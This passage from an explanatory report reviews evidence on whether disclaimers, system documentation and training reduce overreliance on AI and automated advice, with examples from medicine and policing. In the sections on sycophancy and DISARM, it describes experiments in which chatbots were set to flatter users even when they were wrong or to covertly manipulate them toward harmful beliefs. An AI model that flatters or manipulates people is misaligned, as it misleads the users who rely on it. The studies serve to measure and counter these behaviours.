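or about 17%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a warning can fail with most readers even though at least half get through each step. They also show how little a bigger warning might achieve. If every reader noticed it, the share would rise only to 28%. If the recommended action became so easy that 90% of convinced readers took it, the share would rise to 30%, even though no more people had noticed the warning.

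Wogalter and colleagues give advice on each step. Colour, large print and symbols help people notice a warning, as does putting it close to the hazard in time and space. In one study they cite, 98% of participants noticed a warning attached to the filing cabinet they were working with. The text should name the hazard, its consequences and a specific way to avoid it. By that standard, "Check important info", the second half of ChatGPT's disclaimer, is weak because readers have to work out what is important and how to check it. Making a warning personal can also help. In another study, people complied more often when the warning included their name.

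### Habituation

The more often people see a warning, the less likely they are to notice it the next time. Psychologists call this habituation. Wogalter and colleagues suggest changing a warning's wording or appearance to slow habituation, and cite an experiment in which people learned more about the hazards of alcohol from a rotating set of labels than from a single one.

A general disclaimer also appears with right and wrong answers alike, and rewording it does not change that. Like the dosing program that presented every dose the same way, it does not help people decide which answers to check. A specific warning attached only to doubtful answers could help, and people would see it less often, which should slow habituation. But such a warning is unlikely to appear on every wrong answer. If five of a chatbot's 100 answers are wrong and only three of those carry the warning, readers might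 be less likely to check the other two than before the warning was introduced.

### Experiments with general disclaimers

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested the disclaimer on 186 medical students. The students diagnosed three written cases, then read feedback attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the diagnosis they had not chosen. They changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time when the feedback carried a prominent warning and 15.3% without one. The students rarely followed the advice in either group, so the warning had little overreliance to reduce. The researchers also made the cases ambiguous on purpose, so the experiment cannot show whether the warning helps people reject wrong advice in particular.

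Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, did separate right advice from wrong. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They first answered alone, then answered again after seeing a language model's advice. For one group, the advice ended with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". Another group saw the model's least certain words highlighted in red or pink. A third group received reasoning that pointed to an answer without stating it. The table gives the results for the logic questions, only for cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

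| What participants saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 44% |
| Advice with a disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| Advice with uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Reasoning without a stated answer | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting and unstated answers made people significantly more likely to reject wrong advice. They also seemed to make people less likely to accept right advice, although this could be due to chance. If the rates are accurate, the trade-off is poor when the model is usually right. For example, if the model is right in 80 of 100 disagreements, highlighting would lead people to reject about 4 more pieces of wrong advice and 11 more pieces of right advice.

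The disclaimer appears to have improved both rates, but neither change was clearly significant. Bo and colleagues also calculated the ratio of the acceptance rate for right advice to the rate for wrong advice, which rose from 1.17 to 1.62 with the disclaimer (p = .04). But this was the only significant improvement among twelve such comparisons across the two tasks, so it could easily be due to chance. The participants' final accuracy on the logic questions did not differ significantly between the groups.

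The disclaimer helped less with the jar estimates. Advice counted as good if following it would bring a person closer to the true number. With the disclaimer, people avoided fully adopting bad estimates 79% of the time, up from 68%. They also fully adopted good ones less often (39%, down from 47%), though that drop may be due to chance. When the researchers counted any movement towards the advice, the disclaimer made no significant difference. Leaving out the final number had a stronger effect. People resisted bad estimates 43% of the time instead of 15%, but moved towards good ones 67% of the time instead of 91%.

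The experiment's results are hard to apply to everyday use for two reasons. Each person saw the disclaimer only four times, too few to become much habituated to it. The researchers also asked participants not to consult outside sources, so people who read the reminder to verify could do little except think again.

### Changing opinions without changing behaviour

A disclaimer may change how people see a system without changing how much it influences them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a real conflict in their lives. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat whatever the person had done as reasonable. Some participants saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". For others,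 the banner added that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

Both banners made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as less objective. But they did not make people significantly less convinced they were right, or significantly more willing to apologise or make amends. A plainer banner, which said only that the chatbot was an AI, had no detectable effect. The results do not rule out a small effect on how right people felt. They also do not show how the banners would affect people's responses to sound advice, because every participant talked to the flattering chatbot.

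The researchers suggest that people may accept a warning in general and still doubt that it applies to them. The banners also did not make participants feel less understood by the chatbot, and feeling understood may be what persuaded them.

Asking people whether a disclaimer influenced them is a poor substitute for watching what they do. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), an exploratory study with 52 participants, found no significant effect of a disclaimer's placement on how much people said it had influenced them. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating was 3.26 when the disclaimer was in a banner at the top and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. Participants who saw no disclaimer still reported moderate influence, so their ratings probably reflected something else.

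In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review research relevant to the chatbots and assistants that organisations offer to customers, patients and employees. They conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies they examined. They also note that most studies measure whether people relied on an answer, and few measure whether people doubted it or tried to check it, so when a warning fails, researchers often cannot tell which step failed.

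### Describing a system's typical failures

Blanchard and colleagues consider warnings about where a system tends to fail more promising. Their main example is an experiment in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). Its 225 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, sorted satellite images or identified birds. Some worked alone, some had help from a simulated AI, and others had the same AI plus a note whenever a case was of a type it often got wrong. Participants might read that the AI was 20% accurate for this type of case, or that it confused two classes 80% of the time.

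Each participant saw 20 ordinary cases, of which the AI got 19 right, and 10 cases from its weak spots, of which it got 3 right. On the ordinary cases, people with the AI did better than people working alone in all three tasks, whether or not they had the notes. On the weak spots, the notes clearly helped with only one of the six types of case, a pair of similar woodpeckers. People identified these birds less accurately with only the AI's answers than on their own, and the notes brought their accuracy back up.

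On the reviews and the birds, but not the satellite images, people with the AI and the notes were significantly more accurate overall than people working alone. They were not significantly more accurate on any task than people who had the AI but not the notes. Blanchard and colleagues describe the experiment as improving appropriate reliance across all three tasks, which is more favourable than these results justify. With only about 25 people in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

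Even a specific warning can fail to help people correct an AI's mistakes. In the hotel review task, the AI was right about only one in five reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Since each review was either genuine or fake, participants could have been right about four in five by always reversing the AI's verdict. The notes did not significantly improve their accuracy on these reviews. Cabrera and colleagues think participants did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. A note telling them to choose the opposite answer might have worked better.

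### Police and facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares a suspect's photograph with a database and returns the most similar faces. Police forces often describe a match as a lead, not as evidence of guilt. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, who was innocent, for stealing watches after the software matched his driving licence photo to an image from a shop's security camera. The match report included a statement in capital letters that it was not a positive identification.

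The police had paid some attention to the caution. They had put Williams's photo in a line-up, and a security contractor who had seen the theft only in the footage picked him out. But the software is designed to find people who look like the suspect. The ACLU of Georgia, a civil liberties group, points out that a false match can therefore mislead witnesses as well as police. The line-up had the same weakness as the hourly position checks on the Royal Majesty, which relied on the same receiver that had failed. A caution that asks for more evidence is not enough if officers don't know which evidence would be independent of the match.

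Other police forces have done less. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) found that 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people on the basis of a facial recognition match alone, contrary to local standards. In most of these cases, police also skipped basic steps such as checking an alibi, according to Fortune (2025). Christopher Gatlin, who had no apparent connection to the crime scene, was arrested after a detective ran a poor-quality image through the software. He was jailed because he could not pay the $75,000 bond, and he took more than two years to clear his name, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Arrested by AI*.

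These cases show that officers sometimes disregard a clear caution, but not how often, because nobody has counted the matches that police investigated properly or dropped. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit's police agreed not to arrest anyone on a facial recognition match alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. This is more specific than the original caution because it rules out relying on the check that failed. But the departments in the Post's investigation had standards too, so the new rule will help only if someone enforces it.

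### The decline of medical disclaimers

Chatbots have been giving fewer medical disclaimers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked language models released between 2022 and 2025 500 medical questions, three times each. They counted a disclaimer only if the model explicitly said that it was not a medical professional or that its answer could not replace professional advice.

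| Year of the models' release | Answers with a medical disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 (one model) | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The researchers also report that the rate of disclaimers on questions about medical images fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the second figure does not match their results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. The other three 2025 models gave almost none, so the average across all four is about 10%. The figures for written questions do not have this problem.

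The decline in disclaimers may not mean a decline in caution. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, which may be more useful than a reminder that the chatbot is not a doctor. They also used the models through programming interfaces, so they would not have seen any warnings an app displays around the conversation.

Even before disclaimers declined, they rarely appeared where they were most needed. The 2022 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions.

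Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. They did not test how people respond to them, and the experiments above suggest that restoring the same sentence would change little. Adapting the warning to the case could help more. Sharma and colleagues tested only models from early 2025 or before, so their figures may not describe current chatbots.

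### Do disclaimers mainly protect the maker?

Makers may have a reason to display general disclaimers even if they do little for users. A disclaimer costs almost nothing, puts few people off using the product, and lets the maker point out after something goes wrong that it told the user to check. This would also explain the vague wording, since a sentence that covers every possible error is more useful in a dispute than one that describes the most likely errors. Blanchard and colleagues add that organisations that post disclaimers often also promote their systems as reliable, which discourages the doubt that the disclaimers are supposed to create.

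This argument explains some of the evidence better than it explains the rest. Disclaimers may give makers less legal protection than they hope. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's misleading information even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. If makers valued disclaimers mainly for this protection, it would be odd for them to let disclaimers disappear from medical answers, unless they expect their terms of use to protect them equally well. A maker's motive also doesn't determine whether a warning works, since a warning written for legal protection could still prevent an accident.

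Warnings may change behaviour when they are specific and arrive at the right moment. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, asked 488 people to seek advice from a chatbot that was secretly trying to talk them into a harmful belief. After three exchanges, half of them received a notice that the chatbot might be manipulating them, and from then on they saw labels under its messages for the kind of pressure it was using. They could open a label to see the manipulative wording highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

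People moved an average of 15.3 points towards the harmful belief on a 100-point scale without these warnings and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%. The warnings also made people less inclined to act on the advice. The banners about flattery had changed people's opinions of the chatbot but little else. The two experiments differed in subject as well as in the type of warning, so specific wording may not explain the whole difference in results.

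Smith and colleagues measured beliefs right after the conversation. Every chatbot in their experiment was manipulative, so participants could not make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice. In ordinary use, most advice would be honest and the software would sometimes flag it by mistake, so people might learn to distrust sound advice or ignore the labels. A maker that wants to give specific warnings therefore has to find out where its system fails and how often its warnings are wrong.

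## What should the documentation of an advisory system say?

Once a maker knows where its system fails, it has to document these failures in a form that deployers and operators can use. An operator needs answers to six questions before relying on a system's advice.

| What the operator needs to know | Question to answer |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Which decision is the advice for, and about which people? |
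| Operating limits | Under what conditions did the maker design and test the system? |
| Accuracy by condition and group | How often is the system right in cases like this one? |
| Typical failures | Which kinds of case does it tend to get wrong? |
| The meaning of silence | If there is no alarm, how likely is it that there is still a danger? |
| When to stop | What are the signs that the system has stopped working properly, and what should the operator do then? |

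The documentation should state the system's intended use precisely. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that predicts which patients will die during a hospital stay. Its developers wanted doctors to use it to start conversations about palliative care earlier, but someone asked whether it could also help decide who should go to intensive care. That could be dangerous, as an earlier model shows. It had rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die because hospitals sent them to intensive care, where they received more treatment. A doctor who relied on that rating to keep such a patient out of intensive care would withhold the treatment that had made the risk low. According to *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*, the fact sheet for the mortality model therefore rules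 out using the model to prioritise patients for intensive care.

Operating limits are most useful when an operator can check them quickly. *SMART*, a template for documenting clinical AI, includes an example for a model that predicts flare-ups of a chronic lung disease. The example limits the model's use to hospital outpatients aged 40 or over with a confirmed diagnosis.

When a system gives no alert, users can easily misread the reason: it may have checked the patient and found little risk, or it may have had no recent data to check. An instruction about when to stop relying on the system should say what sign to look for and what to do in response. For the officers of the Royal Majesty, it could have read: "If the screen shows DR, the position is only an estimate. Use Loran-C until the satellite signal returns."

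When makers can't answer all six questions about a product, they can still say what they don't know. The proposed *Facts label for transparent communication of AI Risks in mental health technology* calls for an explicit statement if a product has no research behind it.

### Model cards, Model Facts labels and system cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed the model card, a standard document to accompany a trained model. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists the card's nine sections: what the model is, what it is for, factors that may affect its results, how its developers measured performance, the test data, the training data, the numerical results, ethical questions, and any remaining warnings and advice. A model card should report results separately for different groups of people, so that a high average does not hide poor performance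 for some of them. The card helps developers compare models and helps regulators decide what to ask about them, but a description of the training data is less useful to an operator in the middle of a shift.

Sendak and colleagues designed the one-page Model Facts label for clinicians. Like the product information for a drug, it has sections on uses, directions and warnings. Their example, for a sepsis model, warns clinicians not to use the model outside the settings where it was tested, after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or in intensive care without further evaluation. It also warns against using the model to assign treatment automatically, which addresses the problem Adam Hart faced in Nevada, where an alert came with an instruction to give fluids. Each hospital needs its own version of the label, with results from its own patients, and has to update it when the model changes.

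AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards when they release major models. These describe the model and its safeguards, and report tests of its abilities and dangerous behaviour. They can run to more than 100 pages and mainly serve researchers, regulators and companies that build products on the model. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash will rarely learn from a system card how often the chatbot is right about rashes. A deployer that uses the model for a single task, such as sorting dermatology referrals, could write something closer to a Model Facts label.

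### A worked example: the Epic sepsis alert

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays and published the results in 2021. About 7% of the patients had sepsis. At the alert threshold the researchers used, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, according to Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis for whom the system correctly raises no alert. At these rates, 1,000 hospital stays would turn out as follows:

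| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 23 | 47 | 70 |
| No sepsis | 158 | 772 | 930 |
| **Total** | **181** | **819** | **1,000** |

Only 23 of the 181 alerts, or about 13%, are correct (the study's figure, from unrounded data, was 12%). The absence of an alert lowers a patient's chance of sepsis only slightly, from 7% to 5.7% (47 in 819).

Only about five of every 1,000 hospital stays involved an alert for a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, so the alert seldom added to what clinicians were already doing.

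These numbers would support a limitation statement like this one:

> This alert estimates the risk of sepsis in adult hospital patients. In a test at one university hospital, it missed two in three patients with sepsis, and about seven in eight alerts were false. About 1 in 17 patients without an alert had sepsis. Results may differ in your hospital. Examine the patient before acting on an alert, and do not delay treatment because there is no alert.

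The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic's information sheet gave an area under the curve (AUC) of 76% to 83% for its sepsis model. The Michigan researchers measured 63%. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so tossing a coin would achieve 50%.

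The AUC figure would have been little help to a nurse even if it had been right. The AUC covers every possible alert threshold, so it does not show how many cases the alert misses at the threshold a hospital chose. It also does not account for how common sepsis is. Sendak and colleagues write that the AUC "provides no actionable guidance" for a clinician who has just received an alert.

The two AUC figures differ mainly because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said that Epic had in effect trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. He added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that mattered less to hospitals and patients.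 Documentation that gives an accuracy figure should therefore explain what counted as a correct answer.

Epic objected that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it (Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts but missed even more of the 70 patients, and it would not have changed the AUC. But tuning might have improved the model.

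Results from other hospitals suggest that Michigan was not unusual. Patel and colleagues combined three studies covering 11 sites and found an average AUC of 65%. In one of those studies, the AUC at nine hospitals ranged from 54%, barely better than chance, to 72%. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several conditions and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A cancer hospital would have needed to know this before buying the model, but could not have learned it from a single range of 76% to 83%.

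### What has happened to the alert since

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. They tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. To compare the health systems, they set the alert threshold in each to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

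| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Patients with an alert who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of a reliable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 82% | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 85% | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 90% | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 92% | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. Epic's figures for the new version, 83% to 86%, were also much closer to the outside results than its figures for the first version had been. The researchers did not test whether patients fared better.

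Each hospital still needs its own documentation. A score of 20 would set off an alert at Michigan but not at the other three, and a hospital that copied MetroHealth's threshold of 35 might miss many more cases than it expected. The share of correct alerts also depends on the time window. If every score above the threshold counted as an alert, staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours.

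The last column of the table shows an easily overlooked operating limit. The model can't produce a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who already had sepsis by then. At Michigan, these patients made up 30.1% of sepsis cases. The alert caught 60% of the remaining 69.9%, or about 42% of all cases if the excluded ones count as missed. An emergency department nurse can't infer anything about a patient's risk from the lack of an alert in the first hour.

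### How complete is published documentation?

*Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models* (Lu, Callahan and colleagues, 2022) compared the documents that Epic gave users of 12 popular models, including the original sepsis model, with 220 items from 15 sets of reporting guidelines. The documents contained a median of 39% of the applicable items. All 12 gave the AUC, but only four described a test on outside data and only one gave the specificity. Fewer than 10% included a warning about when to stop using the model.

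Counting items gives minor and vital information equal weight, and few readers would want all 220. The reviewers were also generous, counting a line that told hospitals to contact Epic's support staff as a description of how to test a model in a new setting. After the researchers shared a draft of their results, Epic added measures of statistical uncertainty and details of how it handled missing data.

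Documentation that includes most of the required items can still be inaccurate. The document for the sepsis model contained 71% of the items required on a Model Facts label, but its main performance figure was well above what outside researchers found.

Newer audits of other makers' products have found similar gaps. Fewer than a fifth of the 168 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in 2024 had complete sensitivity and specificity figures in their public summaries, and 15.5% reported patients' race or ethnicity (*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration in 2024*). *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 95.5% of devices did not report study participants' demographics. In Japan, none of 20 approved radiology products gave complete information on ethnicity,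 sex and age, and 16 gave only the number of cases (*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*).

The US audits examined public summaries, and makers may give customers more detail. But a hospital still choosing between products may have only the public summaries.

### Do operators read it?

There is little direct evidence on what the documentation should say. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, found that having a card had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. But the people who download models are mostly developers, and a download does not show that anyone read the card. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a European study, reports that model cards are not yet widely used and that clinicians lack the time, training and information from manufacturers to check AI tools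 themselves.

Operators who read the documentation may not understand it. In a workshop on the documentation of a sepsis model, 24 participants understood about 65% of it on average. Obstacles included jargon, unexplained abbreviations and dense tables.

In *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) showed eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts a model card, a Model Facts label and a checklist for academic papers. Participants liked the model card least and the first page of the Model Facts label most. But they thought the label left out important information about the patients in the training data, which clinicians wanted so they could judge whether the model suited their own patient. They also found the AUC hard to interpret. The participants were a small group of volunteers who saw the documents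 in a fixed order, and their preferences do not show which document would lead to better decisions.

The US health IT agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed to drop its requirement for model cards in health record software, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The final rule of October 2026 removed the requirement, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

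### Getting the key limits to the bedside

*"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) raises the concern that model cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects. A similar objection applies to operators, because a nurse may have seconds to respond to an alert, while a regulator has weeks to study a long technical file. Shortening the file for the nurse would leave the regulator without the evidence needed to check the maker's claims.

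Many of the people Mingels and colleagues interviewed favoured layers of information inside the software. The operator would see the most important limits next to the advice and could open a one-page summary, then the full technical document. All three should use the same test results, so that a hospital can trace the short version back to its evidence.

For the original sepsis alert, the top layer might read "About 1 in 8 of these alerts is right. Examine the patient before treating." This note would not help the 47 patients in 1,000 whom the system misses, because it would appear only with an alert. A warning that the absence of an alert does not rule out sepsis has to appear somewhere the nurse already looks, such as beside the vital signs in the patient's record. The newer version could display "No reliable sepsis score until the blood count is back" during the first hour instead of leaving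 the space blank.

In interviews, some AI experts wanted the software to block predictions for patients outside the model's limits, or to show a pop-up warning. Some clinicians preferred to judge for themselves whether a model suited a patient. One pointed out that a 72-year-old may be fitter than someone in their sixties, so a strict age limit could withhold useful advice. Others expected clinicians to tire of pop-ups and stop reading them, a risk that applies to any displayed warning.

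Sendak and colleagues wrote that their label needed rigorous testing before adoption, and six years later Mingels and colleagues described it as still not thoroughly tested. The label borrows from the "drug facts box", a short table of a medicine's benefits and harms. Researchers have evaluated the box in several randomised trials. A hospital could test a sepsis label in a similar way by displaying it on some wards and not others, then comparing how many cases staff miss and how many patients they treat unnecessarily.

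## Does training reduce overreliance?

Many operators never read the documentation, so organisations often use training to pass on what it contains, and sometimes the law requires them to. But training can teach different things. A hospital using Epic's original sepsis alert could teach its nurses about automation bias. It could teach them how this particular alert fails, including how many sepsis cases it misses. Or it could have them treat simulated patients for whom the alert is wrong or does not go off.

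A nurse who has only heard about automation bias may check more often, but still won't know which alerts to doubt. Knowing how the alerts fail helps the nurse decide. Months of apparently trouble-free use tend to distort a nurse's sense of how often the alerts fail, and practice can correct it.

### Telling people about automation bias

Skitka tested training in the follow-up experiment that compared individuals with two-person crews. The researchers told all 144 students that the monitoring aid could be wrong, but varied what else they told them. As in the first experiment, the aid gave six wrong prompts and failed to announce six events.

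| What the students learned | Wrong prompts followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid's prompts | 3.84 |
| They must check the prompts | 3.31 |
| They must check the prompts, and people tend to rely too much on such aids | 2.59 |

Explaining the problem to students reduced their commission errors by about a third compared with the ordinary instructions, but they still followed 43% of the wrong prompts. Ordering students to check, without the explanation, made no significant difference. Showing half of the students the word "Verify" with every prompt, right or wrong, made no significant difference either.

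The training had no effect on omission errors. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, regardless of training. A wrong prompt gives trained students a chance to remember the lesson, but to catch an unannounced event they have to watch the gauges the whole time, and knowing about automation bias doesn't make that easier.

The students faced these errors in the same session as the training, so the experiment does not show how long the benefit lasts. The benefit also may not extend to professionals. In *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), Mosier and colleagues explicitly trained professional flight crews about automation bias and also tested display prompts reminding them to verify, but neither had a detectable effect. Pilots already learn to cross-check their instruments, so the training may have added little. Some of those who saw a false engine fire warning also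 remembered supporting signs that had never appeared. A pilot with such a memory is unlikely to learn from the mistake unless someone reviews the recording with them afterwards.

Holding people accountable for their decisions has produced a similar difference between students and pilots. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that students made fewer omission and commission errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But when Mosier and colleagues held professional pilots accountable, the pilots' performance did not change significantly. In an analysis added afterwards, pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

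Accountability works by making people face personal consequences for errors they fail to notice, so its effect depends on which errors an employer punishes. More accountability could increase overreliance in a nurse like Melissa Beebe, who feared discipline for wrongly overriding an alert.

### Learning how a system fails

Few experiments have tested teaching people about a particular system's failures separately from giving them practice with those failures. The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which Cabrera and colleagues gave people notes about an AI's weaknesses. The notes rarely helped, perhaps because people did not know what to do instead of following the AI.

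Practice could teach users what to do when a system fails, but a reliable system rarely fails during an ordinary training course. If a system is wrong in 1% of cases, about 60% of trainees who work through 50 typical cases will see no errors, so trainers have to plant some.

In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 participants ran a simulated process control system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended how to deal with them. The researchers recorded how much of the relevant information each person looked at before accepting a diagnosis, which shows whether people are checking even when the advice is right. Participants who had encountered rare failures of the aid during training checked significantly more.

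The researchers concluded that exposure to failures reduces complacency but may not prevent it completely. People who checked least were the most likely to follow a wrong diagnosis, so more checking should reduce errors. But the experiment had only 24 participants, so it is better evidence about checking than about how many errors the training prevents.

Planted errors can also make trainees too distrustful. Someone who practises on a system that is wrong one time in five may later reject much of the advice of a system that is wrong one time in 100. Trainers can reduce this risk by stating the true error rate and including cases where the right decision is to accept the advice. They also need to include cases in which the system gives no alert. Practice with wrong alerts may not prepare people for missing ones, given that Skitka's training reduced only commission errors.

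People also need to find out afterwards whether the advice was right. In Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 second-year medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked through a practice case, ranking possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Their accuracy improved overall, but 26 students did worse after using the chatbot, while 65 did better.

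Students in both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy had not changed. They apparently noticed that it had influenced them, but not whether it had helped. Hayden and colleagues recommend that teachers discuss the case with students afterwards. The researchers did not compare these students with others who had missed the lecture, so the results do not show whether the lecture protected anyone.

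### Physicians trained to use language models

Longer courses have not prevented errors either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

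Physicians who received only unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some altered ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the drop in scores was probably larger among those who read the altered advice.

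Part of the 14-point difference may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of wrong advice, because the physicians in the comparison group had good advice on the same three cases. An earlier trial gives an idea of how large that benefit can be. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians, also in Pakistan and trained in AI, scored an average of 71.4% if they could use a language model and 42.6% if they could not. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points.

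If the whole 14-point loss in the later trial came from the three altered cases, it would be about 28 points on each of them. Access to a language model raised scores by almost exactly that much in the earlier trial. Physicians who recognised and ignored every planted error might therefore have done about as badly as the group did. The physicians and perhaps the cases differed between the trials, so the match could be a coincidence. But the later trial had no group that worked on those three cases without AI advice, so it cannot separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice.

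The trial also cannot show whether the training helped, because every physician had received it. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or 25. The trial does show that physicians with 20 hours of training still performed worse with partly wrong advice than with good advice.

Training may also fail to correct underreliance. In the earlier trial, the language model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who had access to it. Some physicians may have rejected good suggestions, and others may not have asked the model the right questions.

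Trained physicians did better still when they were shown information about the AI's accuracy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which again contained errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models from different families produced the ratings. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations, although the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

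This may overstate how well the traffic light would work in practice. The researchers wrote the errors into ChatGPT's advice themselves, so there was no particular reason to expect the other models to make the same ones. A real case that misleads one language model may mislead the others too, and the light could then be green beside a wrong diagnosis.

### Does knowing more about AI help?

General education about AI may increase reliance before it reduces it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were more prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people with the strongest backgrounds in AI. The researchers compare the pattern to the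 Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

If individuals follow the same pattern as they learn, a short introductory course could leave them more likely to accept wrong advice than no course at all. The survey cannot confirm this, because it compared different people at one time instead of following anyone through a course. It also included few experts. Only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both of its factual questions about AI correctly.

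In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, which teaches warfighting and the responsible use of AI. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw the advice and could change their answer. On the easier images, when the AI's advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and accuracy in practice. (The researchers also give rates of 3.9% and 9.0%, but these appear to be shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right.)

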